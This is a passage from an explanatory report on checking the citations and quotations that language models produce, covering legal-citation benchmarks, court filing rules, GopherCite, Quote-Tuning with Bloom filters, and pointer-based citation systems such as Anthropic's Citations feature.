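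They then built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 entries that measures how well AI systems detect each type. A thousand entries are excerpts from 245 of the old appellate briefs, and the researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 are statements by older language models about what a given case decided. The researchers checked these statements against Westlaw and found that 42 were right.

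GPT-5, working as an agent, was the best of the five models they tested. It could look up citations in CourtListener, open and search opinions, and search the web, with up to 30 steps per excerpt. After each step it updated a list that marked every citation, quotation and legal point as correct, hallucinated or pending. The agent is therefore a model judge that uses mechanical checks as tools. The table gives the share of errors each agent caught in the 390 test entries.

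| Error | How the researchers planted it | GPT-5 | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Changed the volume, reporter or page to an implausible value | 100% | 58–97% |
| Wrong case name | Swapped in the name or citation of another real case | 97.1% | 53–94% |
| Wrong page | Changed the pincite | 18.2% | 16–26% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 82.6% | 33–67% |
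| Misrepresented content | Changed the legal point so that it became false | 84.0% | 50–56% |

Two of the high scores may overstate the agent's ability. The planted non-existent citations had implausible numbers, so they were probably easier to spot than the ones models invent. Most of the misrepresentations in the full benchmark (258 of 416) come from the older models' statements, which can be wrong about the whole subject of a case. Such errors are easier to catch than a lawyer's slight overstatement of a holding.

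Across all types, GPT-5 caught 82.8 per cent of the errors (its recall, R) and had an F1 score of 60.5 per cent. F1 combines recall with precision (P), the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for P gives

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.605 × 0.828) / (1.656 − 0.605) ≈ 0.48

which agrees with the 47.6 per cent that Liu and colleagues report. Suppose a law clerk runs the agent on a stack of filings with 100 errors. It will flag about 174 passages, of which 83 are errors and 91 are sound, and it will miss 17 errors. A smaller share of its flags will be right in ordinary filings, where errors are rarer. A clerk could use them to decide what to read first, but not as grounds for a sanction.

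Gaps in CourtListener cause some of the false alarms. The test set included 129 correct citations that the database lacks. GPT-5 flagged 31 of them, while Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, flagged 85, apparently because it treated a failed lookup as proof that the citation was invented. Some other flags were right. The researchers found more than ten slips in the original briefs, such as "216 F.3d 659" where the lawyer meant "276 F.3d 659", and corrected the answer key.

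### Wrong pages and altered quotations

All five models did badly on page numbers, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the data. Page breaks come from the publishers' printed volumes, and free copies of an opinion often leave them out. An agent can therefore find the right case and sentence but have no way to tell whether the sentence is on page 511 or 514.

The missed quotations need another explanation, because a program that has the opinion can search it for the quoted words. One planted error changed "specifically falls within those carve-outs" to "specifically resides within those exclusions". Searching for the whole quotation would have exposed the change, but the agent had instructions to search for short, distinctive fragments and key noun phrases. A fragment such as "dispute over arbitrability" still matches the opinion, so the agent may accept the whole quotation.

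Other misses had more to do with how the agent worked. In a quarter of the misses the researchers examined, it used up its 30 steps, often by repeating failed searches. In another 21 per cent, it returned its answer in the wrong format, stopped early or overlooked part of the excerpt.

Searching in fragments helps because lawyers may change a quotation if they mark the change, as with the bracketed capital in "[I]t is the duty". An exact search for the whole string can therefore fail on an honest quotation. Fixed code could drop the bracketed words, split the quotation at each gap and check that every remaining piece appears in the opinion in the same order. Given a clean text, this would catch all the planted synonyms, but it would still raise some false alarms over trivial differences, such as "fact checking" for "factchecking". Software that copies the quotation directly from the opinion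 would avoid the problem.

### When the model has the page

To test whether missing page breaks were the whole problem, Verma gave models the text of the cited page. The test covered 14 configurations of 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model received that page with the paragraph citing it, taken from a court opinion or a brief, and had to decide whether the page supported the point.

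When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the errors. When only the page number changed, they flagged 37 to 61 per cent in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs. Better access to data would therefore help with page numbers, but it wouldn't be enough if a model still made the final decision.

In the jury example, Verma changed the cited page from 1464 to 1467, which deals with a company's business reasons in an antitrust dispute. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "expressly holds" that a court must adopt a consistent view of the answers, though nothing like that appears on the page. For about two thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted, its explanation referred to text that wasn't there. A reviewer would need to see the page itself, since the explanation could make a bad citation look checked.

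A text search would have caught many of these errors without a model. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a passage that included a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92 per cent of the time. But the search must look in the right case. In another of Verma's examples, the quoted words come from *Rubinstein v. Collins*, which cites the case being tested, so a search of that case could fail even with the correct page number.

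Verma then changed the prompt to instruct models to confirm that any quoted words appear on the page, and not to accept a page merely because it covers the right topic. The models caught more wrong pages, with gains of 10 to 28 percentage points on court opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs, but they also rejected sound citations more often. On court opinions, GPT-5's catch rate for wrong pages rose from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, and its false-alarm rate rose from 11.6 to 16.9 per cent.

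Verma concludes that the prompt made models flag more pages overall without making them more selective. That is too strong for Claude Opus 4.6. Its detection rate on court opinions rose from 36.5 to 51.5 per cent, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 4.1 to 5.1 per cent. But it had started with the lowest detection rate of all the models, and it still missed almost half of the wrong pages.

The test is slightly harsh. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88 per cent of the time, so a few of the pages marked wrong may support the point. The newest models Verma tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, now have successors, which seem to have no published scores on either this test or LePhantomCite.

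In October, Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announced a new free checker that extracts each case citation, checks that it is authentic and uses a language model to help judge whether it supports the text. Its developers tested it on 26 filings with false citations, which took about eight minutes each, but the announcement gives no rate of misses or false alarms.

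### Citations that only subscribers can look up

Many court decisions never appear in a printed reporter. Lawyers often cite these unpublished opinions by a database number such as "2022 WL 4637582", which can be looked up only in Westlaw, so anyone without a subscription may be unable to tell whether the case exists. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* reports that, in a quick look through recent entries in Charlotin's database, most of the filings with invented citations had at least one of this kind.

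Further searching can sometimes find a case when its Westlaw number returns no match. One of the old briefs cited *Alamar Ranch v. County of Boise* by its Westlaw number, and CourtListener had no match. GPT-5 tried the number there three times and ran several other searches. At step 20 it searched the web for the legal point and found the opinion on a government site, with the same date as in the citation. It still couldn't check the cited page, because that copy doesn't show Westlaw's page numbers.

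Practice Source suggests that Westlaw and Lexis should let anyone verify their citation numbers. The service would need to return only a case's name, court and date to show whether the case exists and is the one named, so the companies could keep charging for the text. Rule 32.1(b) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure already requires parties to file a copy of any federal opinion they cite that is not in a publicly accessible database, and Practice Source would extend a similar duty to trial courts.

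In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson call for free public access to all court opinions in an official standard format. They point to Canada, where a free database called CanLII covers every jurisdiction. An Ontario tribunal could reasonably expect people to confirm a case with "a simple search on CanLII". But software agents can't run that search, because CanLII does not allow them access.

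The tribunal's decision also shows how an official citation format can replace page numbers. The citation "2025 HRTO 2715 at para. 37" identifies the decision and the paragraph by number. Neither number depends on a publisher's page breaks, so a program could check the cited paragraph in any accurate copy.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that courts screen documents automatically at filing. Walter (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, proposes that filers submit the cited cases with their documents, so that software can review them before the filing enters the record. A screen that relied on CourtListener alone could not reject every citation it failed to find, because the older briefs averaged nearly nine such citations each. It could instead request a copy of each missing case, which the filer could supply quickly if the case were real.

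### What courts require

Penalties have not stopped filings with invented citations. National Law Review's *Citation Not Found* describes a recent case in which both sides submitted them, and the judge sanctioned all four lawyers and cancelled their trial.

Most of the new rules make the person who signs a document responsible for its citations but don't specify how to check them. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in a Florida court represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Courts can impose sanctions if this is untrue, according to LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026), and the rule also covers people without a lawyer, according to National Law Review. Connecticut's state courts require filers to verify AI-produced citations independently and may end a case if they don't, according to Law360's *Connecticut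 Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

Some federal courts insist on a human check. Under guidelines from the Eastern District of Oklahoma, relying on automated output alone is not enough. In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, required human review of every filing that uses AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). But a human check adds little if the person only confirms that the case exists, which a lookup can do.

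If courts required lawyers to link their citations, software and readers could test the links. A 2020 New York order already lets judges in the state's Commercial Division require hyperlinks to cited authorities, according to National Law Review. The lawyer Oliver Roberts has proposed a broader "hyperlink rule" that would have lawyers link every opinion, statute and regulation they cite to a reputable legal database. eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* (2026) reports that several judges planned to watch how an Illinois court system implements the rule. Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* quotes an ethics specialist, Tyler Maulsby, who doubts that the rule would reduce invented cases and worries about the burden on lawyers.

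A model can invent a link as easily as a citation, but a dead link is easy to detect, and a working one lets a reader see the name of the case at once. However, the proposal exempts people who represent themselves, even though they file many of the invented citations, and an opponent without a subscription cannot use a link to a paid database.

A copy of the opinion is more useful than a link, because software can search it for the quotation and, if the copy shows page breaks, check the cited page. But courts can't assume the copy is genuine. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge ordered the lawyers to produce the cases they had cited, and they filed opinions that ChatGPT had also made up.

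## GopherCite and Quote-Tuning: training models to quote

Searching a source for the quoted words exposes an altered quotation after a model has written it. Developers have also tried to prevent this by training models to quote exactly. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) quoted from pages found by a search engine, and Quote-Tuning (2024), a method from Johns Hopkins University, trained models to quote from memory. Both used models far weaker than current ones, but many of the weaknesses they exposed come from the method, so a stronger model trained the same way would have them too.

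### An answer, a title and a quotation

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) use code to make sure that a quotation is exact and ask people to judge whether it supports the answer.

GopherCite passes the user's question to Google Search and gives the resulting pages to Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The model writes a single string containing the answer, the source's title in round brackets, and the quotation in square brackets. Percent signs mark where each part starts and ends, so a program can separate them. In one example about the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, the answer is "A Great Dane dog", and the quotation is a sentence that lists the characters, including "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo".

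The answer always comes before the quotation, so the probability of the whole output splits like this:

P(answer, quotation | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quotation | answer, question, documents)

The model produces an answer and then finds a quotation to support it. The quotation may have nothing to do with why the model gave that answer, and Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee a connection. This doesn't matter much for checking the claim, since a reader can judge the evidence without knowing how the model arrived at the answer.

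### Forcing the quotation to be exact

A language model writes by scoring every fragment in its vocabulary (Gopher's has 32,000) and drawing one. Constrained decoding rules out some fragments before the draw. In GopherCite, a small program tracks which part of the template the model has reached. In the answer, it allows any fragment, but in the title it allows only text that exactly matches the title of a supplied document. In the quotation, it allows only fragments that continue a passage in the documents, or the mark that closes the quotation. For example, if the quotation has reached "their talking Great" and the source continues with "Dane", the model can write "Dane" or close the quotation, but it can't write "Terrier".

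This guarantees that the quotation passes the lower levels of checking, because the source exists and the wording matches. The guarantee doesn't cover the answer, which is free text. The model can also end the quotation at any point, including just before a qualification.

Exact quotation alone does not ensure that a response is reasonable and supported. In an early comparison, before any special training, Menick and colleagues gave Gopher a few examples and used constrained decoding to make it quote exactly. Raters found 20.7 per cent of its responses to explanatory questions both reasonable and supported. In another version, Gopher wrote only the answer, and code copied the most similar sentences from the page. That version scored 42.1 per cent, although it also had the advantage of choosing among eight attempts.

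### Raters, 60 training steps and a reward model

Training a model to quote well requires examples of good quotation, and paying people to write them is expensive. Menick and colleagues instead had Gopher generate tens of thousands of candidate responses and paid people to pick the good ones.

The raters mainly judged whether each response was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and "supported", meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They saw the quotation and the title of the page, but not the page itself, and were not supposed to look anything up. To find careful raters, the researchers first gave 100 people the same 20 comparisons and kept the 24 who met a threshold of 85 per cent agreement with the researchers' own ratings. The pool eventually grew to 113 people.

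The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good examples. It took only 60 steps of 128 examples each, because the researchers stopped early to preserve Gopher's general abilities and the variety of its answers. Afterwards, about 75 per cent of the model's quotations on new questions were exact, even without constrained decoding. Copying is evidently easy for a large model to learn, but readers who can't tell which quarter of the quotations is inexact still have to check them all, a problem that constrained decoding removes.

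The next step was to train a reward model, a smaller language model that judges responses by predicting which of two people will prefer. It gives each response a single number. Its training data consisted of 33,242 pairs of responses. Raters compared most of the pairs, and code built the other 5,817 from FEVER, an existing fact-checking dataset.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, which makes responses with high scores more likely. Code subtracted a penalty if the response broke the template, named a document the model had not received, or misquoted the source (ignoring capitalization). Menick and colleagues needed this penalty because their constrained decoding was still an incomplete prototype. Quote-Tuning later used a mechanical check for the entire reward, not just part of it.

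### Results with and without abstention

The tests used 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with short answers, and 121 from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions that call for explanations. The table shows the share of responses that raters found both plausible and supported.

| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first response | 50.4% | 36.4% |
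| After reinforcement learning, first response | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 responses | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

In the last two rows, the system generated many responses and the reward model selected the one with the highest score. This helped more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning also made the responses more alike, which may be why the model trained with it gained less from choosing among 64 responses on Natural Questions.

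Answers and paragraphs that people had selected for Natural Questions scored 83.5 per cent on the same scale. GopherCite's 80.0 per cent may be no worse, because with so few questions the margin of error is about six points either way. On ELI5, raters preferred GopherCite's answers to the top Reddit answers 42.9 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

GopherCite also uses the reward score to determine when to abstain. If its best response scores below a fixed threshold, it replaces the response with "I don't know". The developer sets the threshold, and raising it makes the system answer fewer questions. When GopherCite attempted 70 per cent of the questions, the share of good responses among them rose to about 90 per cent on Natural Questions and 80 per cent on ELI5.

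Abstention withholds good responses as well as bad ones. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, the system without abstention gives 80 good responses and 20 bad ones. With abstention it gives about 63 good responses and 7 bad ones, so it withholds 17 good responses to avoid 13 bad ones. The tradeoff is better on ELI5, where it withholds about 11 good responses and 19 bad ones. Whether abstention is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does compared with no answer.

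Menick and colleagues also tried using the probability that the model assigned to its own response, but the reward score separated good responses from bad ones more reliably. However, the reward model learned from people who judged whether a quotation was convincing, so a false answer with a convincing quotation will pass.

### Supported answers that are false

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite people to repeat myths and misconceptions. Raters found 59.3 per cent of GopherCite's responses to it plausible and supported. When they compared the answers alone with a list of correct ones, only 22.2 per cent were both truthful and informative. Gopher without quotations scored 21.2 per cent, so learning to quote made almost no difference to this score.

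The share of truthful answers fell from 31.0 to 22.4 per cent. This is probably partly because TruthfulQA counts "no comment" as truthful, while GopherCite ran without abstention in this test and tried to answer nearly everything.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an article on the drink: "Red Bull's slogan is 'it gives you wings'." The quotation is exact, but raters were too generous in marking the answer as supported, because a slogan is poor evidence of what a drink does.

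Stricter raters would not solve the whole problem. When someone asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that no other fruit does, and quoted a page that makes the same claim. Raters rejected the answer as an explanation but correctly marked it as supported. Botanists would call the claim false, since the specks on a strawberry are tiny fruits with the seeds inside. The error is in the source, so comparing the answer with the quotation can't reveal it.

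Requiring a quotation for every claim can also push a model towards a false answer when no source states the true one. For example, a model can't support the true answer that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings if no page says so. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, because it found an article debunking it.

### Selective quotation and debate

A quotation can also mislead by what it leaves out. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing one study when several others have failed to replicate it. A model might likewise present one side of a dispute as settled fact.

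GopherCite's training did little to discourage quoting out of context. The raters and the reward model saw only the quotation and the title, so neither could detect whether the next sentence on the page retracted the claim. Raters were also told to favour answers that "make you read less", for instance because the evidence was shorter. This saves readers time, but it also rewards a model for cutting context.

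An answer can also omit qualifications from its source. Asked if microwave ovens destroy nutrients, GopherCite answered no and added that microwaving "might actually promote nutrient retention". The source page included the qualification "in some cases". The quotation included it too, so a careful reader could have noticed the omission, but the raters accepted the answer as supported.

Menick and colleagues suggest addressing this with debate, an earlier AI safety proposal in which models argue against each other and a person judges. One model would quote evidence for a claim, and another would look for quotations against it. In the Maravia example, the second model could answer the fourth-quarter quotation with the full-year figure, which would make the mistake obvious.

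Debate might also help with claims that no short quotation can support. To show that no US president was an AI researcher, a model would have to list what every president did for a living. In a debate, the judge could accept the claim if the opponent failed to find a counterexample. Menick and colleagues think that statistical claims, such as how many Wikipedia articles on plants contain the word "foam", would need something stronger. A program with a copy of Wikipedia could count those articles.

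The GopherCite paper did not test debate, in which two models argue opposing sides before a judge. Code could check both sides' quotations, so neither model could invent evidence, but a human or model judge would still have to decide which quotation matters more. And if one model finds no evidence against the other's claim, that means little unless the first model is good at searching.

### Rewarding a model for quoting from memory

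GopherCite needs a document to quote from. But language models also memorise parts of their training text, and Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, tried to make use of this. They told models to answer using only information attributable to Wikipedia, without supplying any articles, and measured how much of the output appeared there word for word. Their measure, the QUIP-Score, slides a window of 25 characters (about five words) along the output:

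QUIP-Score = 25-character strings that occur in Wikipedia / all 25-character strings in the output

Complete Wikipedia pages score 99.9%. Text from other sources still scores about 17%, because many common phrases also occur in Wikipedia. The best instruction raised ChatGPT's score on Natural Questions only from 32.8% to 37.0%.

Quote-Tuning uses the same score for training. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, describe a procedure that needs no human ratings:

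1. The model answers each of 20,000 questions 32 times.
2. Code calculates the QUIP-Score of all 640,000 answers.
3. For each question, code looks for two answers of similar length (within 10 per cent) whose scores differ by more than 10 points. If several pairs qualify, it keeps the one with the highest average score.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the answer that quotes more, and less likely to write the other.

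The last step uses direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. Let w be the answer that quotes more and l the other. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ the probability that the original model gave it. The training minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l)) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to the original. The loss falls when w becomes more likely relative to l than it was at the start.

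The model writes both answers in a pair. Zhang and colleagues could have used Wikipedia paragraphs as the preferred answers, but the model's own answers are more likely to fit the question, and training works better on text the model would naturally write. The length rule keeps the model from learning to write shorter answers instead of better-sourced ones.

### Testing for a match with a Bloom filter

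Scoring 640,000 answers requires looking up a very large number of short strings in all of Wikipedia. Quote-Tuning does this with a Bloom filter, a compact record of which strings are in a collection. Marone and Van Durme (2023) had built such filters in *Data Portraits* to let people check what was in a model's training data.

A Bloom filter starts as a long row of bits, all set to 0. To add a string, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns the string into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a string, it calculates the positions again and checks the bits. If any bit is 0, the string was never added. If all are 1, the string was probably added, but other strings may have set the same bits, so the filter sometimes reports a match for a string it doesn't contain.

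The rate of false matches is easy to estimate. Suppose the filter has m bits and k hash functions and holds n strings. Each string sets up to k bits, so the chance that a given bit is still 0 is about e^(−kn/m). A false match needs k bits that are all 1:

false-match rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 bits per string and 7 hash functions, kn/m is 7/10, and the rate is

(1 − e^(−0.7))^7 ≈ 0.503^7 ≈ 0.008

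About 8 in every 1,000 absent strings would therefore seem to match. Using more bits per string lowers this rate. The filter that Marone and Van Durme built for the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of training text, uses about 14 bits per string, takes up 27 gigabytes, and is designed for a rate of 1 false match in 1,000. When they tested it on newspaper articles published after the Pile was compiled, the rate was 7 in 10,000. Cutting the target to 1 in 10,000 would increase the filter's size to about 36 gigabytes.

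The guarantee of no misses covers only the exact strings stored in a filter. A different capital letter or an extra space can prevent a match. To save space, the Pile filter also stores only consecutive, non-overlapping blocks of 50 characters. Only a copied passage of at least 99 characters is certain to contain a whole block, so the filter can miss shorter quotations. Complete Wikipedia pages have a QUIP-Score of 99.9, so the Wikipedia filter behind that score must store overlapping strings.

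False matches have little effect on Quote-Tuning scores. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, they would add less than one point to an answer's score, while ordinary phrases account for about 17 points.

### What Quote-Tuning changed

The headline gain of 130 per cent comes from a test in which Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter open model from 2023, continued passages from Wikipedia. Its QUIP-Score rose from 25.7 to 59.2. On Natural Questions, the chat version rose from 34.9 to 54.5, a gain of 56 per cent, and three other open models gained 30 to 50 per cent. Llama 2 also improved on ELI5, from 26.8 to 41.4, although it had not trained on those questions. Training lowered scores by less than two points on each of four tests of general ability.

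Quoting more seems to have made the model somewhat more truthful. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6 to 51.5 per cent, although nothing in the training rewarded truth. For example, the model's answer about the colour of the sun from space changed from yellow to white, which is correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that quoting helped because Wikipedia is fairly reliable. The answers also became a little more cautious, and the share that were informative fell from 92.0 to 89.5 per cent. One answer, to a question about whether rats are good at cooking, was that the model had no information, which counts as truthful but not informative. Such answers don't count towards the combined figure, so caution can't explain the whole gain.

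GopherCite had shown no such gain on the same benchmark, but the two results are hard to compare. People judged GopherCite's answers, while fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged Quote-Tuning's. GopherCite could also quote any web page that Google returned, whereas Quote-Tuning rewarded only matches with Wikipedia.

### A match without its context

A Bloom filter gives only a yes or a no, so it can't return the article in which a string appears or the sentences around it. Of the six levels of checking, Quote-Tuning confirms the wording but doesn't identify the source or the place.

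A short string can match text about a different subject. One answer from a Quote-Tuned model ends by calling Kareem Abdul-Jabbar "one of the greatest basketball players of all time". That description is fair, but the same words would match in an answer about a mediocre player if Wikipedia used them about anyone. A match may even come from a sentence that denies the claim, since an article debunking a myth usually has to state the myth.

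The QUIP-Score also barely drops when a quotation contains a small but serious error, such as a wrong digit in a year or dose. A 300-character passage contains 276 overlapping strings of 25 characters. If the model copies the passage perfectly except for one digit in the middle, 25 of those strings no longer match the source, but the score is still 251/276, or 91 per cent.

The score also doesn't show whether the quoted text is one continuous passage or several fragments. A 60-character quotation contains 36 of these strings, and six separate 30-character fragments contain the same total, six each. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that longer quotations are preferable and that their score doesn't distinguish between the two cases. The model could combine phrases from six articles into a sentence that none of them supports.

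Text that matches a source can also be out of date. The Quote-Tuned model correctly gave 28 September 2017 as the start of the 14th season of *Grey's Anatomy*, while the original model gave a date in 2018. But the Quote-Tuned model's output also described the season as "currently ongoing", years after it had ended. Someone reading the same words on a dated page would have known they were old.

Still, a match is some evidence that an answer is accurate. Weller and colleagues checked 50 answers from each quarter of the QUIP scale by hand and found hallucinations in 6 per cent of those in the top quarter, compared with 20 per cent in the bottom quarter. Highlighting the matches can also save readers time. In the passage with one wrong digit, every other character belongs to some matching string, so the digit would be the only gap in the highlighting. A reader could spot it at once, although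 the overall score does not show it.

A second tool can recover the context. *StarCoder* (2023), a paper on a code-writing model, pairs a Bloom filter with a full search index of the training data. The filter quickly flags code that may be copied, and the user can then search the index to find where it came from. In Marone and Van Durme's test, the filter took 0.015 seconds per document, while an equally accurate full-text search took 11.28 seconds. A developer could therefore use the filter for the millions of lookups in training and the index for the few passages that a reader wants to trace.

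Teaching a model to recite its training data carries a separate risk, because some of that data may be private or copyrighted. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding quotations only from trusted public sources such as Wikipedia.

### Training for quotation since 2024

Later work has mostly returned to supplying the model with a source. *GRACE* (2026), which tests small models on Canadian law, shows one reason. When the researchers withheld the statute, both models they compared produced many more quotations that could not be traced to it. One of them, CLeAR-4B, cited 78.1 per cent of the relevant sections when given the statute and 16.5 per cent from memory. Larger models remember more, but a legal quotation has to match the statute exactly.

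Developers have also trained models to quote without GopherCite's raters. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, trained two models with about 350 million and 1 billion parameters, small enough for a phone or a cheap computer. A larger model wrote 4,000 example answers with quotations, and the researchers corrected them and removed every invented quotation. They then trained a model on these examples, used it to write answers for about three million more, and filtered the output again. In about 5 per cent of the examples they replaced the question with an unrelated one, to teach the models to refuse when the sources don't contain an answer. This worked only partly. When asked for the name of Magnus Carlsen's wife, with sources that never mention her, the model ended up giving a general account of the chess player's life.

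*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) describes a model that needed only 365 training examples to learn to copy more from the passage it is given. On FaithEval, which tests whether answers follow the supplied text, its accuracy was 12.2 to 24.5 per cent higher than the best earlier method's. The model also did best when the passages contradicted real-world facts. This is intended, but it means the model will repeat a source's errors, much as GopherCite did with the strawberries.

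Some newer rewards check which evidence a model chose as well as whether it copied the words correctly. *Veri-R1* (2025) compares the model's selection with a list of the correct evidence:

evidence reward = items in both sets / items in either set

If the list has two sentences and the model picks both plus an irrelevant one, the reward is 2/3. Fixed code can calculate this, and a model can't earn the full reward by picking everything. But the method works only for questions whose correct evidence someone has already identified. Training a model to label the claims it can't support needs a different kind of reward.

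The largest models now reproduce quotations almost without error. In *Verifiable by Construction*, every quotation that Claude Opus 5 attached to its clinical claims passed the verbatim check, as did 98.9 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure was 69.0 per cent. Three lightweight models, including Haiku, left more than 40 per cent of their claims without an exact quotation.

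*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models often produce quotations that differ from the source by only a few fragments. It tested constrained decoding much like GopherCite's, in which a program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document's identifier or a quotation. Developers can also avoid copying errors by having the model point to a passage and software insert the text. Langlais and colleagues decided against this because a model that writes its own quotations can trim them to the relevant words, whereas Anthropic's pointer-based system sometimes returned an entire paragraph.

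## Claude's Citations feature and VerbatimRAG: letting software copy the quotation

In pointer-based citation, the model only names a place in a supplied document, such as a sentence or a range of lines, and ordinary software copies the text from that place. The model can't garble the quotation because it never writes it. GopherCite protected its quotations by limiting which fragments the model could write next. Pointers give the same protection more simply, and the model has less to write because a position is shorter than a passage.

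The protection matters most for small models. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters extracted safety information from 300 US accident reports and quoted its evidence. With four worked examples in the prompt, only 54 to 59 per cent of its quotations were exact, depending on how the researchers chose the examples. The largest models already copy almost perfectly, so they benefit mainly from the lower cost and the guarantee.

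### Deterministic quoting

In April 2024 Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, described an early version of the method, which a team at the medical-device designer Invetech was developing for healthcare. It works like this:

1. Software splits the source documents into passages, preferably paragraphs, and gives each one a unique title.
2. The model receives the passages relevant to a question. It writes an answer in which each quotation carries the title of its passage.
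3. Software throws away the model's version of the quotation and looks up the title. If the title exists, the software inserts the stored passage. If not, it treats the quotation as invalid.
4. The screen shows the inserted passages on a blue background and the model's own prose on white.

In a test with 60 items, all the text on a blue background was exact. Of the quotations, 92 per cent were relevant, compared with 90 per cent for an ordinary retrieval system, a difference of about one item. The 8 per cent that were irrelevant are a concern because they appear on the same trusted blue background as the good ones. Hallucinations in the model's own prose fell from 12 to 2 per cent, but the new version also had a different prompt, so the copying may not be the cause.

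### How Anthropic's feature works

Anthropic launched Citations in January 2025 for developers who use Claude through its API. The programmer Simon Willison linked it to Yeung's pattern and noted that the feature handles the parts that are hard to build (Willison (2025), in *Anthropic’s new Citations API*).

According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Citations*, a developer sends one or more documents with the question and turns citations on for all of them. Software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. For material such as transcripts or bullet points, the developer can instead supply ready-made blocks, which the software doesn't split. Claude then writes its answer, using an internal format to mark the sentences or blocks it cites. Software converts those marks into positions and copies out the cited text.

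The answer comes back in pieces, and each piece can have its own list of citations. A program can use these lists to match claims to their sources. Onweller and colleagues had no such record, so they had to guess which sentences a citation covered.

A document might read, "The grass is green. The sky is blue." If a user asks what colour the grass and sky are, the response contains two cited pieces.

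| Field | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's text | the grass is green | the sky is blue |
| Document number | 0 | 0 |
| Start position | 0 | 20 |
| End position | 20 | 36 |
| Copied text | "The grass is green. " | "The sky is blue." |

Counting starts at zero, so the first document is number 0 and the "T" of "The grass" is character 0. The end position is that of the first character after the passage. The first sentence has 19 characters and is followed by a space, so the second sentence begins at character 20. A program can confirm the citation by extracting characters 0 to 19 from the document and comparing them with the copied text, which includes the space.

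For PDFs, the response gives a quotation's position only as a range of pages, so a program has to search those pages for the sentence. Page numbers also start at 1 in each file. In a PDF of a court opinion that begins on printed page 1458, a passage on page 1464 would come back as page 7, and someone would have to convert that number before using it as a pincite.

If the developer supplies blocks, the response gives the block numbers. Search results work the same way, as Anthropic's *Search results* explains, and each citation also includes the title and address the developer attached to the result.

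### What a valid pointer guarantees

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Citations* still stated that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The current version omits that sentence but describes the same mechanism. A pointer is valid if the developer supplied the document, the position exists in it, and the copied text matches the text at that position. The feature will not cite any other document or location.

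The guarantee doesn't cover the document's title, which the developer supplies and the software repeats. If someone uploads Maravia's 2024 growth figures under the title of the 2025 release, every citation will be valid but carry the wrong title.

It also does not establish that the passage supports the claim. If Claude wrote "the grass is blue" and pointed to the first sentence, the software would correctly return "The grass is green." Code that checks positions would not detect the contradiction, though a reader would see it at once.

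Real errors are subtler. Willison gave Claude an essay about AI in 2024 and asked for the main trends. Claude answered that 18 organisations now had models ranking above the original GPT-4. The cited passage was about rankings on one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, but Claude left that out. A reader who opens the copied text can easily spot the omission.

A claim can also come back without a citation. Code can detect that a piece has no citation but not whether it contains a claim. In the example about grass and sky, the uncited pieces include "According to the document," and the word "and". A fail-closed rule applied to every uncited piece would therefore hide or flag a lot of harmless text.

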